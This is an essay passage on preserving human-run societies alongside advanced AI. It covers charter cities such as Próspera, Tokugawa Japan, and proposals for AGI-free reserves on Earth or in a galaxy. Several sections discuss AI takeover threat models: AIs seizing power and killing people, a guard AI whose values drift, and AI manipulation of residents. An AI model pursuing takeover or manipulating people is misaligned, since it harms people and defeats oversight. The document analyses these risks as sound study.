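States claim almost all habitable land, so founders usually need a state's permission. Honduras first offered it in 2011, inspired by the economist Paul Romer's idea of "charter cities", new cities with their own rules. Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), an article hostile to such zones, reports that opponents brought more than 50 legal challenges and that the Supreme Court struck the scheme down in October 2012. That December, Congress removed the four judges of the constitutional chamber who had ruled against the scheme. In January 2013 it amended the constitution to create similar zones under a new name, Employment and Economic Development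 Zones, or ZEDEs, and a detailed law followed eight months later.

Honduras Próspera's *Claimants' Memorial* (2025) lists several protections that investors received. It is the developer's own case against the state, so it presents the history from one side. Three articles of the constitution provided for the zones. Under the 2013 law, existing investors would keep their rights after a repeal for the term of their stability agreements, with a transition of at least ten years. Honduras had also promised Kuwaiti investors 50 years of stability in a treaty. The company argues that it is entitled to the same, because Honduras had agreed to give it the best terms it gave any other foreign investor. The company and the state signed their own stability agreement in 2021.

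The company planned to make money by charging residents a fee for running their local government and by developing and selling land. It offered low taxes and a legal system based on common law, and it raised over US$166 million. The law required 90% of the zone's workers to be Honduran. The company says it brought running water and English classes to the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock, and that 40% of the village depends on the zone.

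A developer who earns money from fees and land sales wants more residents, much like a town below its ideal size in Tiebout's model. A group that separates to protect a way of life has to turn away some people who could pay, so it will need another source of income or members willing to pay more.

### Repeal and arbitration

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in late 2021 on a promise to abolish the zones, and Congress repealed the 2013 law in April 2022. Congress also began removing the zones from the constitution but never finished. Sarmiento (2026), in *CNA pide mesa de diálogo para definir futuro de las ZEDE*, reports that in September 2024 a majority of the Supreme Court found both the law and the constitutional amendment behind it incompatible with constitutional articles that cannot be amended, including those on territory and the justice system. The ruling applied retroactively, as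 if the zones had never been lawful.

The company objects that the court had upheld the framework three times before, that the Castro government had packed the court, and that the judges admitted their retroactive ruling had no precedent. These complaints may be justified, but the zones were created only after Congress removed four other judges.

The two sides also disagree about how much the public cared. The company cites a poll in which 3% of Castro's voters named opposition to the zones as a main reason for their vote. Tercera Información calls the zones a central issue in the elections of 2021 and 2025. Both could be right, because a party can make abolition its policy even if few people base their vote on it. Founders need the consent of any party that may govern next, and Próspera had the support of only one side of Honduran politics.

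Honduras Próspera and two affiliates filed their *Request for Arbitration* (2022) under a free trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. The case went to the World Bank's International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID). Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025) put the claim at US$10.7 billion, nearly a third of what Honduras produces in a year.

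The claim is now much smaller. In October 2025 the company asked for US$1.63 billion, the difference between what it says its business would have been worth (US$1.69 billion) and what it says the business is worth now (US$63.7 million). It also wants US$1 million for moral harm such as threats and harassment. Alternatively, it asks Honduras to restore its rights and pay for the losses so far. A figure of US$10.6 billion still appears in the memorial, but only as the average "intrinsic value" of the full business plan. IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026) still gives the old figure of US$10.8 billion for the claim.

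Honduras has lost two procedural arguments. In February 2025 the tribunal decided that the investors did not have to go through Honduran courts first. In March 2026 it refused to consider its own jurisdiction separately because that question was too closely tied to the rest of the case, according to *Honduras’ Bid To Bifurcate $1.6B Island City Arbitration Denied By Tribunal* (Mealey's, 2026). Honduras left ICSID in 2024, but this did not stop the arbitration. A new president, Nasry Asfura, signed the ICSID convention again in March 2026, and membership took effect on 16 August, according to *Honduras Returns to the World Bank's Arbitration Court* (Mason, 2026).

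Próspera continues to operate. La Prensa's *Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it agreed to work with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA on biotechnology. In September it appointed its own civil prosecutor. Lopez (2026), in *PGR no descarta acudir a tribunales por nombramiento de fiscal*, reports that Dagoberto Aspra, who heads the office that represents the state in court, thought the appointment violated Honduran law. His office then filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, and on 22 September Próspera proposed talks, according to El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026). Two days later Cruz (2026), in *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026*, still described the zones as "legally void". A more business-friendly government has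 therefore not restored the zones, and the arbitration is still pending.

Even a victory might not restore the jurisdiction, because the trade agreement lets a state pay damages when a tribunal orders it to return property. That would suit a developer whose loss is mostly financial. But the payment would go to the developer, and residents who had moved there to live in a human-run town would still lose it.

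Other founders have tried to do without a host state by building at sea, which is known as seasteading. In 2019 the American Chad Elwartowski and his partner lived on a small platform off Phuket, just outside what they took to be Thailand's territorial waters. The Thai authorities accused them of violating the country's sovereignty, an offence that can carry the death penalty. The couple fled, and the navy towed the platform ashore. The platform had stood well inside Thailand's 200-mile zone, where the coastal state has authority over artificial islands under the law of the sea.

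### A jurisdiction that refuses advanced AI

Suppose a country of five million people has secure borders and bans advanced AI at home with its population's support. It could keep human teachers and judges, because they work in the same place as the people they serve and the law can require that they be human. It could do the same for much other local work, such as nursing, cooking and repairing roofs. Foreign AI systems can't take these jobs unless the country lets them in.

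World prices would still affect a country that banned AI. Suppose the country pays for imported medicine by keeping accounts for foreign firms. AI elsewhere then lowers the price of bookkeeping by 90% and the price of medicine by 50%. An hour of bookkeeping now buys only a fifth as much medicine as before, even though nobody in the country has broken the ban. The country could make its own medicine, but a small population would struggle to make all the drugs it used to import.

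By contrast, people in a country with plenty of energy or minerals could become rich without using AI, since AI companies abroad would pay well for these resources. But their government would then depend less on its citizens, which the ban was partly meant to prevent.

Money and people can also leave. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour firms that rely on AI, because these firms can copy a skilled system for the price of the computing power while their rivals spend years training each worker. They also expect people to stop learning skills that they think AI will soon take over. This could happen even under a ban, because a student who expects the next government to lift it has little reason to spend eight years training as a radiologist. People would have to believe that the ban will last for decades. Próspera's investors thought they had a 50-year guarantee, but the Honduran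 Congress repealed the law behind it within ten years.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who give in. The argument is strong for companies, since a company that loses its customers has to close. But a country can protect inefficient firms with tariffs for a very long time, as long as its people accept lower incomes and don't emigrate, and nobody takes its land. Whether a poorer country can survive next to much richer ones is therefore partly a political and military question.

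Media are harder to keep out than machines. AI systems abroad could produce films, news and companions for anyone with a phone, and these might persuade residents to drop the ban even if no foreign government intended it. The country could censor what comes in, as Alexander's islands are allowed to. But people can only choose freely to stay if they know what life is like elsewhere, and Tiebout and Nozick both assumed that they do. Blocking more foreign media therefore makes residents' decision to stay weaker evidence that they want to live there.

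Finally, the difference in wealth can turn into a difference in military power. Suppose the country and its neighbour start with economies of the same size, and the country grows by 2% a year while the neighbour, using AI, grows by 20%. After 20 years the neighbour's economy is about 26 times as large. If the neighbour then spent 4% of its national income on its army, its military budget would exceed the country's entire national income.

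### Efficiency and autonomy

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a general argument about this kind of trade-off in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (2026). By autonomy he means, roughly, the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue its plans even when others turn hostile. He thinks people who reason in economic terms overlook autonomy because its benefits come later than the gains from efficiency and are harder to measure. On this view, a country that stops making medicine because imports are cheaper saves money every year, but its accounts don't show that its suppliers can now threaten it.

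Some readers replied to Ngo's essay that economics has absorbed much of this thinking since the 1970s. An economist can treat self-sufficiency as insurance and ask whether it is worth the price. Suppose self-sufficiency costs 10% of income every year, while trading carries a 2% chance each year of an embargo that costs 40% of that year's income. The expected loss from trading is then 0.8% of income a year, so self-sufficiency costs far more than it can be expected to save.

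The answer changes if an embargo would force the country to give up its independence permanently. A 2% yearly risk becomes a 64% chance over 50 years, and a group that separated to govern itself might well pay 10% of its income to avoid that. Both sides can accept this arithmetic and still disagree about how often dependence leads to an irreversible loss. Economic data from ordinary years provide little evidence about that.

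Efficiency can also support autonomy. One commenter suggested that if landownership is the main source of extreme wealth, a tax on land values, which economists like for its efficiency, would protect people from the power that such wealth brings. Trade makes a country richer, and a rich country can buy better defences. If it buys from several rival suppliers, no single one can cut it off, whereas a country that grows all its own food can starve after one bad harvest. These are good arguments against complete self-sufficiency, but they are weaker if all the suppliers depend on the same few AI companies, or if becoming rich requires the technology that the country has banned.

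### Japan before and after 1853

Japan tried something similar for more than two centuries. In the 1630s its military rulers, the Tokugawa shoguns, expelled the Portuguese, tried to stamp out Christianity, and forbade Japanese people to go abroad on pain of death. They still allowed some controlled foreign trade. Dutch merchants traded from a small artificial island at Nagasaki, Chinese merchants traded in the city itself, and some goods came through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands.

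The policy long achieved what the shoguns wanted. Japan had over two hundred years of almost unbroken peace, its cities grew, and its customs and ranks changed much more slowly than they would after 1853. Japan also had a large population and lay far from the European powers, which had little reason to force their way in. But the shoguns did not let anyone leave, so their order's long survival is not evidence that its members preferred it. Nozick's framework and Alexander's would both have ruled out the ban on leaving.

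Closure also cost Japan fairly little income. The economists Daniel Bernhofen and John Brown used the country's sudden opening to estimate what it had lost by not trading, and in 2005 they put the loss at no more than 8 or 9% of national income in the early 1850s. Their estimate assumes the technology Japan already had, so it leaves out any loss from missing two centuries of foreign inventions, including the steam warship.

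In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships and a letter from his president asking for relations. He returned the next year with a larger fleet, and the shogun's government agreed to open two ports. The government already understood the danger. The Dutch had sent it regular reports on the outside world, and their king had written in 1844 to warn Japan that Britain had just defeated China. But Japan had no fleet that could meet the threat.

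Treaties signed in 1858 then took away some of the goods a border is supposed to protect. Japan could no longer set its own tariffs, and foreigners accused of crimes there were tried by their own consuls instead of Japanese courts. Prices also changed quickly. Gold was worth about five times its weight in silver in Japan and about fifteen times abroad, so merchants could roughly triple their money by exchanging silver for gold in Japan and selling the gold abroad. Large amounts of gold left the country before the government changed its coinage in 1860.

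Japan's case supports Ngo's worry about hostile outsiders, but it counts against seeking autonomy by staying technologically behind. Losing a little income each year did not threaten the closed country, but over two centuries its weapons fell decisively behind foreign ones. At the growth rates in the earlier example, a country without AI could fall about as far behind within twenty years. Japan stayed independent only by adopting foreign industry and building a conscript army, and in 1876 its new government forbade most former samurai to carry swords.

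## Reserving the Earth, or a galaxy, for people who want no advanced AI

A country that bans AI may soon be too weak to defend itself, so its survival would depend on what stronger neighbours choose to do. Two proposals posted on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, rely on whoever controls the most powerful AI to set a place aside and protect it.

### A sanctuary on Earth

*Sanctuary for Humans* assumes that people have made AI safe and now have to decide whether to fill the universe with biological humans much like themselves or with something stranger, such as digital minds. The stranger future might be much better. If a digital life is worth as much as a biological one and uses a thousandth of the resources, the same galaxy can hold a thousand times as many good lives. But people who expect to be replaced can hardly judge this fairly, because they are reasoning "with a gun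 pointed at" their heads.

The essay's remedy is to promise everyone alive a safe place first. People would wall off the Earth, or the whole Solar System, for humans forever. They could then debate what to do with the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. If the reserve turned out to be a mistake, it would waste one star system out of perhaps a septillion (10²⁴).

The promise only helps if people who fear advanced AI believe it. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) will still keep the promise in ten thousand years has a good reason to vote against creating one. People may also want more than survival. A woman who hopes her descendants will explore the galaxy loses that hope if they are confined to one planet, however safe.

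### A galaxy without AGI

The second proposal comes from an author who writes as kh. *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world* addresses anyone who might let an AI improve itself until it far surpasses people, a process that some writers call "foom". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. kh asks that every living person be able to move to a world without it, on these terms:

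- One galaxy has a permanent ban on AGI, except for the AI that enforces the ban.
- Nothing elsewhere in the universe can affect this galaxy, and its residents probably can't see what happens outside.
- Those who choose it wake up on a planet as much like the Earth before AGI as possible, with working institutions, even though many of the people who ran them have stayed behind.
- Nobody may manipulate people before they choose. Ideally, the question would go to each person as they were before AGI existed.

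The guard would only stop the residents from killing themselves with AI. Outsiders would not step in if the residents wasted their galaxy, became fascist, tortured on a vast scale or were about to kill themselves with engineered diseases.

kh also lists options. The ban could last 100 or 1,000 years, which would make it easier to write, since a definition of AI would not have to make sense forever. A person could split into two copies, one that leaves and one that stays. AIs could give the residents textbooks, make death optional or protect a democratic constitution. kh is nervous about such extras, because each would change human life before anyone had time to think about how to live with it.

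A galaxy may be a modest request, because kh estimates that there are about ten reachable galaxies for each person alive. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses a figure of 4 billion reachable galaxies, or about half a galaxy each. Even on that lower figure, three people's equal shares would be enough for a galaxy. kh's minimum is a thousandth of an equal share per person. At that minimum, 100 people could pool their shares to get a galaxy on kh's estimate, but they would need about 2,000 people on the lower one.

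The two proposals have nearly opposite aims. *Sanctuary for Humans* is meant to make people feel safe enough to consider filling the universe with something other than humans, whereas kh wants developers to rule out replacing the people who exist now. kh puts the chance of such a good outcome below 1%, expecting that companies will probably build AI that disempowers everybody. kh's proposal is mostly a test for optimists, since anyone who expects a self-improving AI to treat people well should be able to picture it keeping this one difficult promise for trillions of years.

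kh answers two criticisms by largely accepting them. One is that developers would fail to secure the option even if they tried. The other is that an AI good enough to provide it would probably provide something better. Neither matters much if the aim is to make developers think harder before they start.

A commenter raised a different objection, that sorting people into a million or a billion galaxies by how much contact with AI they wanted would destroy the unity of humanity. The commenter preferred something between perfect isolation and forcing everybody into the same future. kh's basic version makes only one split, but it ends all contact for good. Copying people would help only a little, because if a man wants to leave and his wife wants to stay, she can keep one copy of him, but the other copy has to leave without her.

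### What the Earth's sunlight costs

A reserve on Earth needs sunlight, which a powerful neighbour might want for itself. The neighbour could collect the Sun's energy with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure surrounding a star, usually imagined as a swarm of separate collectors.

The Earth has a radius R of about 6,370 kilometres and lies at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres from the Sun. It therefore catches πR²/(4πd²) of the Sun's output, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

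People who argue about sparing the Earth usually quote this figure. A gap in a swarm of solar collectors would let out far more light, because the Sun is not a point. Suppose the collectors orbit at 0.3 astronomical units (AU), where 1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To keep the whole Sun visible from the Earth, the collectors must stay out of the cone that joins the Sun's disc to the Earth. The Sun's radius is 0.00465 AU, and the cone is about 30% narrower where it crosses the swarm, so the gap needs a radius of about 0.0033 AU. The gap takes up (0.0033/0.3)²/4, or about 0.003%, of the swarm's sphere. Most of the light that passes through it misses the Earth.

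The gap also has to move with the Earth. *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that this is awkward because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than the Earth does. At 0.3 AU, they orbit the Sun every 60 days. Each collector could turn edge-on while it passed between the Sun and the Earth. A collector in the plane of the Earth's orbit would need to do this for about six hours every 72 days.

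A cruder method would be to keep a band clear all the way around the sphere, which would take up 0.0033/0.3, or about 1.1%, of its surface. Every orbit around the Sun crosses the plane of the Earth's orbit, so orbiting collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing. Alternatively, the builder could use very light sails that hover on the pressure of sunlight.

| What the builder gives up | Share of the Sun's output | The same share of $170 billion |
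|---|---|---|
| Only the light that reaches the Earth | 0.000000045% | $77 |
| A gap at 0.3 AU that moves with the Earth | 0.003% | $5 million |
| A permanent clear band at 0.3 AU | 1.1% | $1.9 billion |

A second layer of collectors beyond the Earth's orbit could catch most of the light that misses the planet, bringing the price back towards $77. But those collectors would warm the Earth.

### The heat that comes back

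Sunlight that a collector absorbs eventually becomes heat. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) models a complete sphere that absorbs all of its star's light and emits the same power as infrared. A swarm at 0.3 AU would therefore send the Earth about as much power in infrared as the Sun now sends it in light. If the Earth also received its normal sunlight through a gap, its energy supply would roughly double, which by a simple estimate would make it about 55°C hotter. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says this heat would cook the Earth unless the builder aimed it carefully. The Sun supplies an average of 340 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. To add less than one watt per square metre, the builder would have to send 99.7% of the Earth's share of the heat elsewhere, perhaps by keeping the radiators edge-on to the planet.

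Collectors outside the Earth's orbit don't block its sunlight, but they do radiate heat back towards it. A complete shell at 10 AU, just beyond Saturn, would receive 13.6 watts of sunlight per square metre, a hundredth of the 1,361 watts at the Earth's distance. To keep a steady temperature, it would have to radiate that much from its outer face. If its inner face were equally warm, it would radiate the same amount inwards. Both faces would be at about −150°C, and every square metre of the Earth would gain roughly 14 watts.

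Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere adds about 4 watts per square metre. Besides hiding the stars, the shell would therefore warm the Earth as much as about three and a half doublings, or roughly 10°C if each doubling causes 3°C.

Only about two parts in a hundred billion of the shell's heat would reach the Earth, but even a tiny spillover rate can ruin a reserve if the neighbour's activity is large enough. A complete shell at a distance of r AU would add 1,361/r² watts per square metre, which falls below one watt per square metre only beyond 37 AU, well outside Neptune's orbit.

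Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that a sphere of solar cells, which work badly when hot, would have to be larger than the Earth's orbit to stay cool enough while letting life on Earth continue. A complete one would still warm the Earth by 140°C, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 AU, which would generate 4% of the Sun's output as electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3°C. It would take nearly twice the Moon's mass in silicon. A builder limited to this design would give up most of the Sun's power, partly to spare the Earth and partly for lack of material.

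An agreement to protect the Earth therefore has to limit heat as well as guarantee sunlight. It also has to protect the Sun, since a superintelligence might extract the Sun's matter to burn it more efficiently. In the discussion of *On Eating the Sun*, one commenter was baffled that people talk so casually about dismantling the Sun, and argued that a roughly democratic society would refuse because most people will want to live on Earth in their own bodies.

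Reserving the whole Solar System would avoid the problems of shade and heat, but the builder would have to give up the use of one star. For a builder who already has a galaxy of 100 billion stars, one star is a smaller share of the total than the sunlight reaching the Earth is of the Sun's output. A builder who starts on Earth, though, has only the Sun at first, so they would have to give up their only star during the period when the reserve is most at risk.

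### Whether a superintelligence would spare the Earth

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he argued against the idea that AI would leave people alone because the Solar System has so much energy to spare. He compared a superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire who had $170 billion at the time. A superintelligence that left the Earth its sunlight would give up the same fraction of the Sun's energy as $77 is of Arnault's wealth, but Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to.

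Yudkowsky also rejected the reply that people could pay for their sunlight through trade. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, but this assumes that each keeps its own land and workers. Suppose people can use the Earth's sunlight to make things worth 1 to an AI, while the AI could use the same light to make things worth 100. The AI would gain more by taking the light than by trading for what people make with it.

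Some readers disliked the Arnault example. He has given around $100 million to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. One reader thought he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species. Others compared the Earth to national parks, which people protect even though they could build on them. A sceptical reader answered that people mostly choose low-value land for parks and keep it for their own enjoyment, and that a superintelligence could find endless other causes as deserving as humanity. Others replied that humans are special because they already exist and created AI.

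Most of these replies do not contradict Yudkowsky's narrower point. He accepts that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but says that whether Arnault spends it depends almost entirely on his wanting to. An AI with a slight concern for people could spare them because doing so would take few of its resources, but this does not show that an AI would have that concern.

Soares doubts that a superintelligent neighbour would leave the reserve alone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an indifferent AI would have a reason to remove them before they built a rival. A ban on AGI inside the reserve weakens that reason because it protects the neighbour as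 well as the residents, at least while the neighbour trusts whoever enforces the ban.

Paul Christiano replied to Soares that sparing people would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources. He put a trillionth of humanity's income at $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on all sorts of minor concerns. He thought pollution from fast industrial growth was a more important danger than a Dyson sphere, and guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. He was more worried about AIs at war with each other, because a delay of a few days, which would hardly matter to a society in the long run, could make one side lose.

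In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates what would happen to people if AIs seized power against their developers' wishes. He puts the chance that the AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive at around 85%, and the chance that this would be enough to protect most people from industrial growth at about 70%. He still expects about half of all people to die, because the takeover itself could kill many, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He says these numbers are guesses.

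One reader objected that a slight preference for something does not necessarily lead to giving up a little for it. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, a billionth of 4 billion galaxies is four galaxies, and an AI that slightly prefers a living Earth to an empty one may prefer four galaxies to either. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources, as people often are. The two sides perhaps disagree mainly about whether AI systems would share that willingness, and nobody has direct evidence from a superintelligence.

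A slight preference could also lead to something less than a reserve. Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take a trillionth of all resources, much less than preserving the Earth, and that a shelter would fall somewhere in between. A reader of *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* argued that conserving three-toed sloths takes a few thousand of them, not a billion, so an AI that wanted to preserve humans as an example of their species could keep a few thousand.

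Even a generous reserve would limit what its residents could become. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs will probably care enough to give people a comfortable life on a tiny share of the universe's resources. Within that share, no human mind could grow to match the strongest AIs, and the residents would have little stored energy to live on once the stars burn out. One commenter thought this outcome depended on a very narrow range of motives, because AIs that cared slightly less about people would let them die out, and AIs that cared slightly more would share real power with them.

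The case for a reserve is strongest when people still hold power, or have built an AI that cares about them. Those in power could then easily spare the Earth, and probably a galaxy. If those in power don't care about people, they have no reason to start caring just because the universe is large.

### Who guards the reserve

A ban on AGI needs someone to enforce it. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Ariel Conn, 2017) summarises three ways of doing so from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the first, a human surveillance state bans the research. In the second, people return to an Amish-style, pre-technological life. In the third, a superintelligent "Gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. People then have helpful robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, but technological progress stalls forever.

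kh's galaxy relies on a guard like the Gatekeeper. A footnote to the proposal concedes that this AI would probably have to stay more capable than the residents forever. The galaxy would therefore contain a superintelligence, though one that has no part in human life beyond the ban. Paying for the guard is easy, at least for a society that already runs superintelligent AI. A commenter on Soares's essay argued that several AI police officers for each person would not cost much compared with the energy that people's own bodies use.

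Saying what the guard should forbid is much harder. Suppose a hospital in the reserve writes a program to read X-rays. Ten years later the program recommends treatments, and ten years after that it runs the hospital. The guard has to stop this at some point, and some doctors will disagree with any point it chooses. Brain implants raise the same difficulty, since people could add them gradually until the implants did most of the thinking. kh would like people to be able to become vastly more intelligent, very slowly and carefully, and doubts that anyone can write a ban in advance that allows this. The guard would have to interpret the ban case by case.

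If the residents' parliament can overrule the guard, a single election could end the ban, and the people who moved there to escape AI would lose what they came for. If nobody can overrule the guard, its mistakes are permanent. A designer could compromise by requiring, say, a 90% vote in each of three successive generations to change the ban. But residents would still depend on the guard to accept the result, because they couldn't force it to.

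The guard's values matter even more because the galaxy is sealed. Alexander's islanders could not escape UniGov, but they could learn about other islands and move between them. If the guard of kh's galaxy began to favour one religion, or decided that the residents would be safer without computers of any kind, they could not call for help and outsiders would not know.

The guard must also improve itself to stay ahead if residents become more intelligent, and every improvement might damage its values. If it upgraded once a century and each upgrade had a one-in-a-million chance of causing such damage, this would probably happen within about 70 million years, a tiny fraction of the trillions of years kh has in mind.

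kh considers the objection that guards might develop other interests and claim most of the galaxy. The reply is that anyone who believes this should also doubt that a self-improving AI would treat people well anywhere. This works against the optimists whom kh is addressing, but it doesn't give anybody else a reason to trust the guard. A person who wants a reserve because they distrust AI would have to trust one AI completely.

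Limiting the guard's powers reduces the harm it could do by mistake. It might control only the factories that make the most advanced chips and never read private messages. But residents could then hide forbidden research more easily, so the guard would have to forbid more kinds of equipment. A short ban helps more, because a guard that has to stay trustworthy for 100 years needs less foresight than one that has to last forever, though somebody still has to make sure it leaves when the ban ends.

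### Persuasion and the price of cutting contact

The ban could end without an invasion if outsiders persuaded residents to give it up. If messages from outside convinced one in 200 of the ban's remaining supporters each year, and nobody changed back, a majority would want to lift it after about 140 years.

Whether that would be a failure depends on how the outsiders did it. They might have sent accurate news that people outside live for 500 years and seem happy, which would give residents good reason to reconsider. Or they might have used AI to find out what each resident fears and made up stories to match. An ordinary person may not be able to tell the difference, and a guard that could would have to read and judge everything, which would give it even more power over what residents believe.

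kh's answer is to cut contact altogether. In one version, the galaxy lies so far away that the expansion of the universe hides all other intelligent activity, and the residents spend a very long time in frozen sleep before their society starts. No outside message could then reach them, however clever it was.

| Contact with outside | Outsiders can persuade residents | Residents can leave | Outsiders can help in a disaster |
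|---|---|---|---|
| Open border and free news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open border, guard filters news | Only through the guard's filter | Yes | Yes |
| Exit allowed, no news comes in | Hardly | Yes, without knowing what awaits them | No, unless the guard calls for it |
| Completely sealed | No | No | No |

Sealing the reserve has serious drawbacks. If an asteroid or an epidemic threatened the reserve's only inhabited planet, nobody would come to help. Residents would have to rediscover every medicine that outsiders had already found. Outsiders who care about torture could not learn whether it was happening inside, let alone stop it.

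A border also can't undo persuasion that happened before people moved in. By the time anyone can offer a galaxy, most people will have lived with AI for years and may have formed their views by talking to it. kh suggests reversing any manipulation as far as possible, or asking the person's earlier self. Either would require an AI that can reconstruct what somebody used to think, and people would have to trust its reconstruction. Recording people's wishes now would be a simpler safeguard, but people who have never lived with superintelligent AI may be as badly placed to judge it as people it has already influenced.

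For a reserve on Earth, filtered news and an open exit seem better than a complete seal. Residents would lose some protection from persuasion, but they could correct a mistake and escape a bad guard. People who think any contact with a superintelligence will eventually become manipulation would disagree, since they would consider only a complete seal safe.

### How long enclaves have lasted

Existing enclaves give some idea of what makes stronger neighbours keep their promises. North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, is home to perhaps 50 to 200 people who have rejected almost all outside contact. India claims the island but leaves the islanders alone and forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of it. In 1880 a British officer kidnapped six islanders, and the two adults soon died. Indian officials later visited with gifts but stopped in the 1990s, partly because outside diseases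 could wipe out the islanders.

The arrangement has survived even though the islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. India did not punish the islanders, and in 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed and left a can of cola on the beach.

India has behaved differently where it wanted the land. A trunk road through the reserve of the Jarawa, who live on nearby islands, brought tourists who came to stare at them. The Supreme Court ordered the government to close that part of the road in 2002, but the traffic continued. In 2022 the government approved a port, an airport and a town on Great Nicobar, partly on land reserved for the Shompen and the Nicobarese. The Sentinelese may be left alone partly because they live on a small island that nobody else needs. A reserved Earth would not have that advantage at first, because any AI industry would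 start there.

The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict technology, show that an enclave can grow without a sealed border. Their population grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to more than 400,000 in 2024. They trade with their neighbours and use outside hospitals. Young people choose as adults whether to join the church, and about 85% do.

That figure partly reflects how hard it is to leave. Most Amish children stop school at about 14, and their families may shun people who leave after baptism. An 85% retention rate sustains the population only because Amish families are large. If each couple has six children and 85% of them stay, each generation is about two and a half times as large as the last. With two children per couple, the same rate would shrink the group to a fifth of its size after ten generations. A reserve with an open exit and small families would therefore need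 to keep nearly all its children or attract newcomers.

Nature reserves provide a larger sample. In *The Uncertain Future of Protected Lands and Waters*, Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019) counted 3,749 legal changes that weakened, shrank or abolished protected areas in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. These changes removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres and weakened it in another 1.66 million. Industrial development and resource extraction were behind 62% of the changes, and 78% have happened since 2000.

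The area that lost protection equals only about 1% of the roughly 50 million square kilometres of land and sea now protected, and the area where governments weakened protection equals about 3%. The recent increase may also partly reflect better records and the growing number of reserves. But changes since 2018 have been large. In 2021 Kiribati decided to reopen the Phoenix Islands Protected Area to commercial fishing. The reserve covers about 408,000 square kilometres, equal to a quarter of the total area where the earlier study found weaker rules. In April 2025 President Trump issued a proclamation to allow commercial fishing in much of a vast marine reserve in the central Pacific.

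Governments can also restore protection. President Trump cut Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by about 85% in 2017, and President Biden restored it in 2021. He could do so because the land was still there. If an AI dismantled the Earth, a later policy change could not bring it back.

These cases suggest that a reserve is safest when its neighbours have little use for it and want to protect it for their own reasons. A superintelligent guard might keep a promise more reliably than a series of elected governments, because its policy wouldn't have to change with each election, but this helps only if it had the right aims to begin with.

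### Children born inside

kh gives the choice to "each current human", so the first residents would all have agreed to the terms. A century later, almost nobody alive in the galaxy would have. If the seal is complete, the children also can't leave.

The founders of a sealed reserve would deliberately deny children born there access to a world that exists outside. One defence is that no child chooses where to be born, and nobody thinks parents today wrong their children because the children can't move to another galaxy. But parents today have no such place to offer. The difference is clearest with medicine. Nearly five million children under five die each year, and a planet that closely copied the Earth before AGI would presumably have similar deaths, even if people outside had cured every disease involved. An adult may accept that risk for the sake of a human-run world, but a two-year-old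 is too young to make that choice.

The US Supreme Court dealt with a milder version of this conflict in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, despite a law requiring attendance until 16. Justice William Douglas objected that the court had considered only the parents' wishes, although a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off important choices before a child is old enough to make them.

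Taken strictly, Feinberg's principle would condemn almost any upbringing, since learning one language or religion well makes a child less likely to take up others. Growing up outside the reserve can also close off a human-run life. If AI companions teach a child from birth and do everything better than she can, she may never develop the skills or the wish to live without them.

A reserve's designer could give children much of what they are owed without exposing them to constant persuasion from outside. The founders could leave a library of the best arguments for and against their decision, written by people before the separation. Medical knowledge could arrive in textbooks that human doctors can check. Each resident could have the right to leave at 18, with time to hear from people who had left and come back. That last provision would be possible in a reserve on Earth but not in a sealed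 galaxy.

If founders insist on a seal, kh's option of a 100-year ban would at least let their great-grandchildren decide whether to renew it. The seal would still have to open before the ban expired, so that they could learn about the outside world before voting.

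## Giving each group its own territory in space

A reserve protects one group but leaves someone else to decide what happens to the rest of the universe. Dividing the whole universe among groups would let people who want a human-run society, those who want to become digital minds and those who want a strict religious order each govern their own territory.

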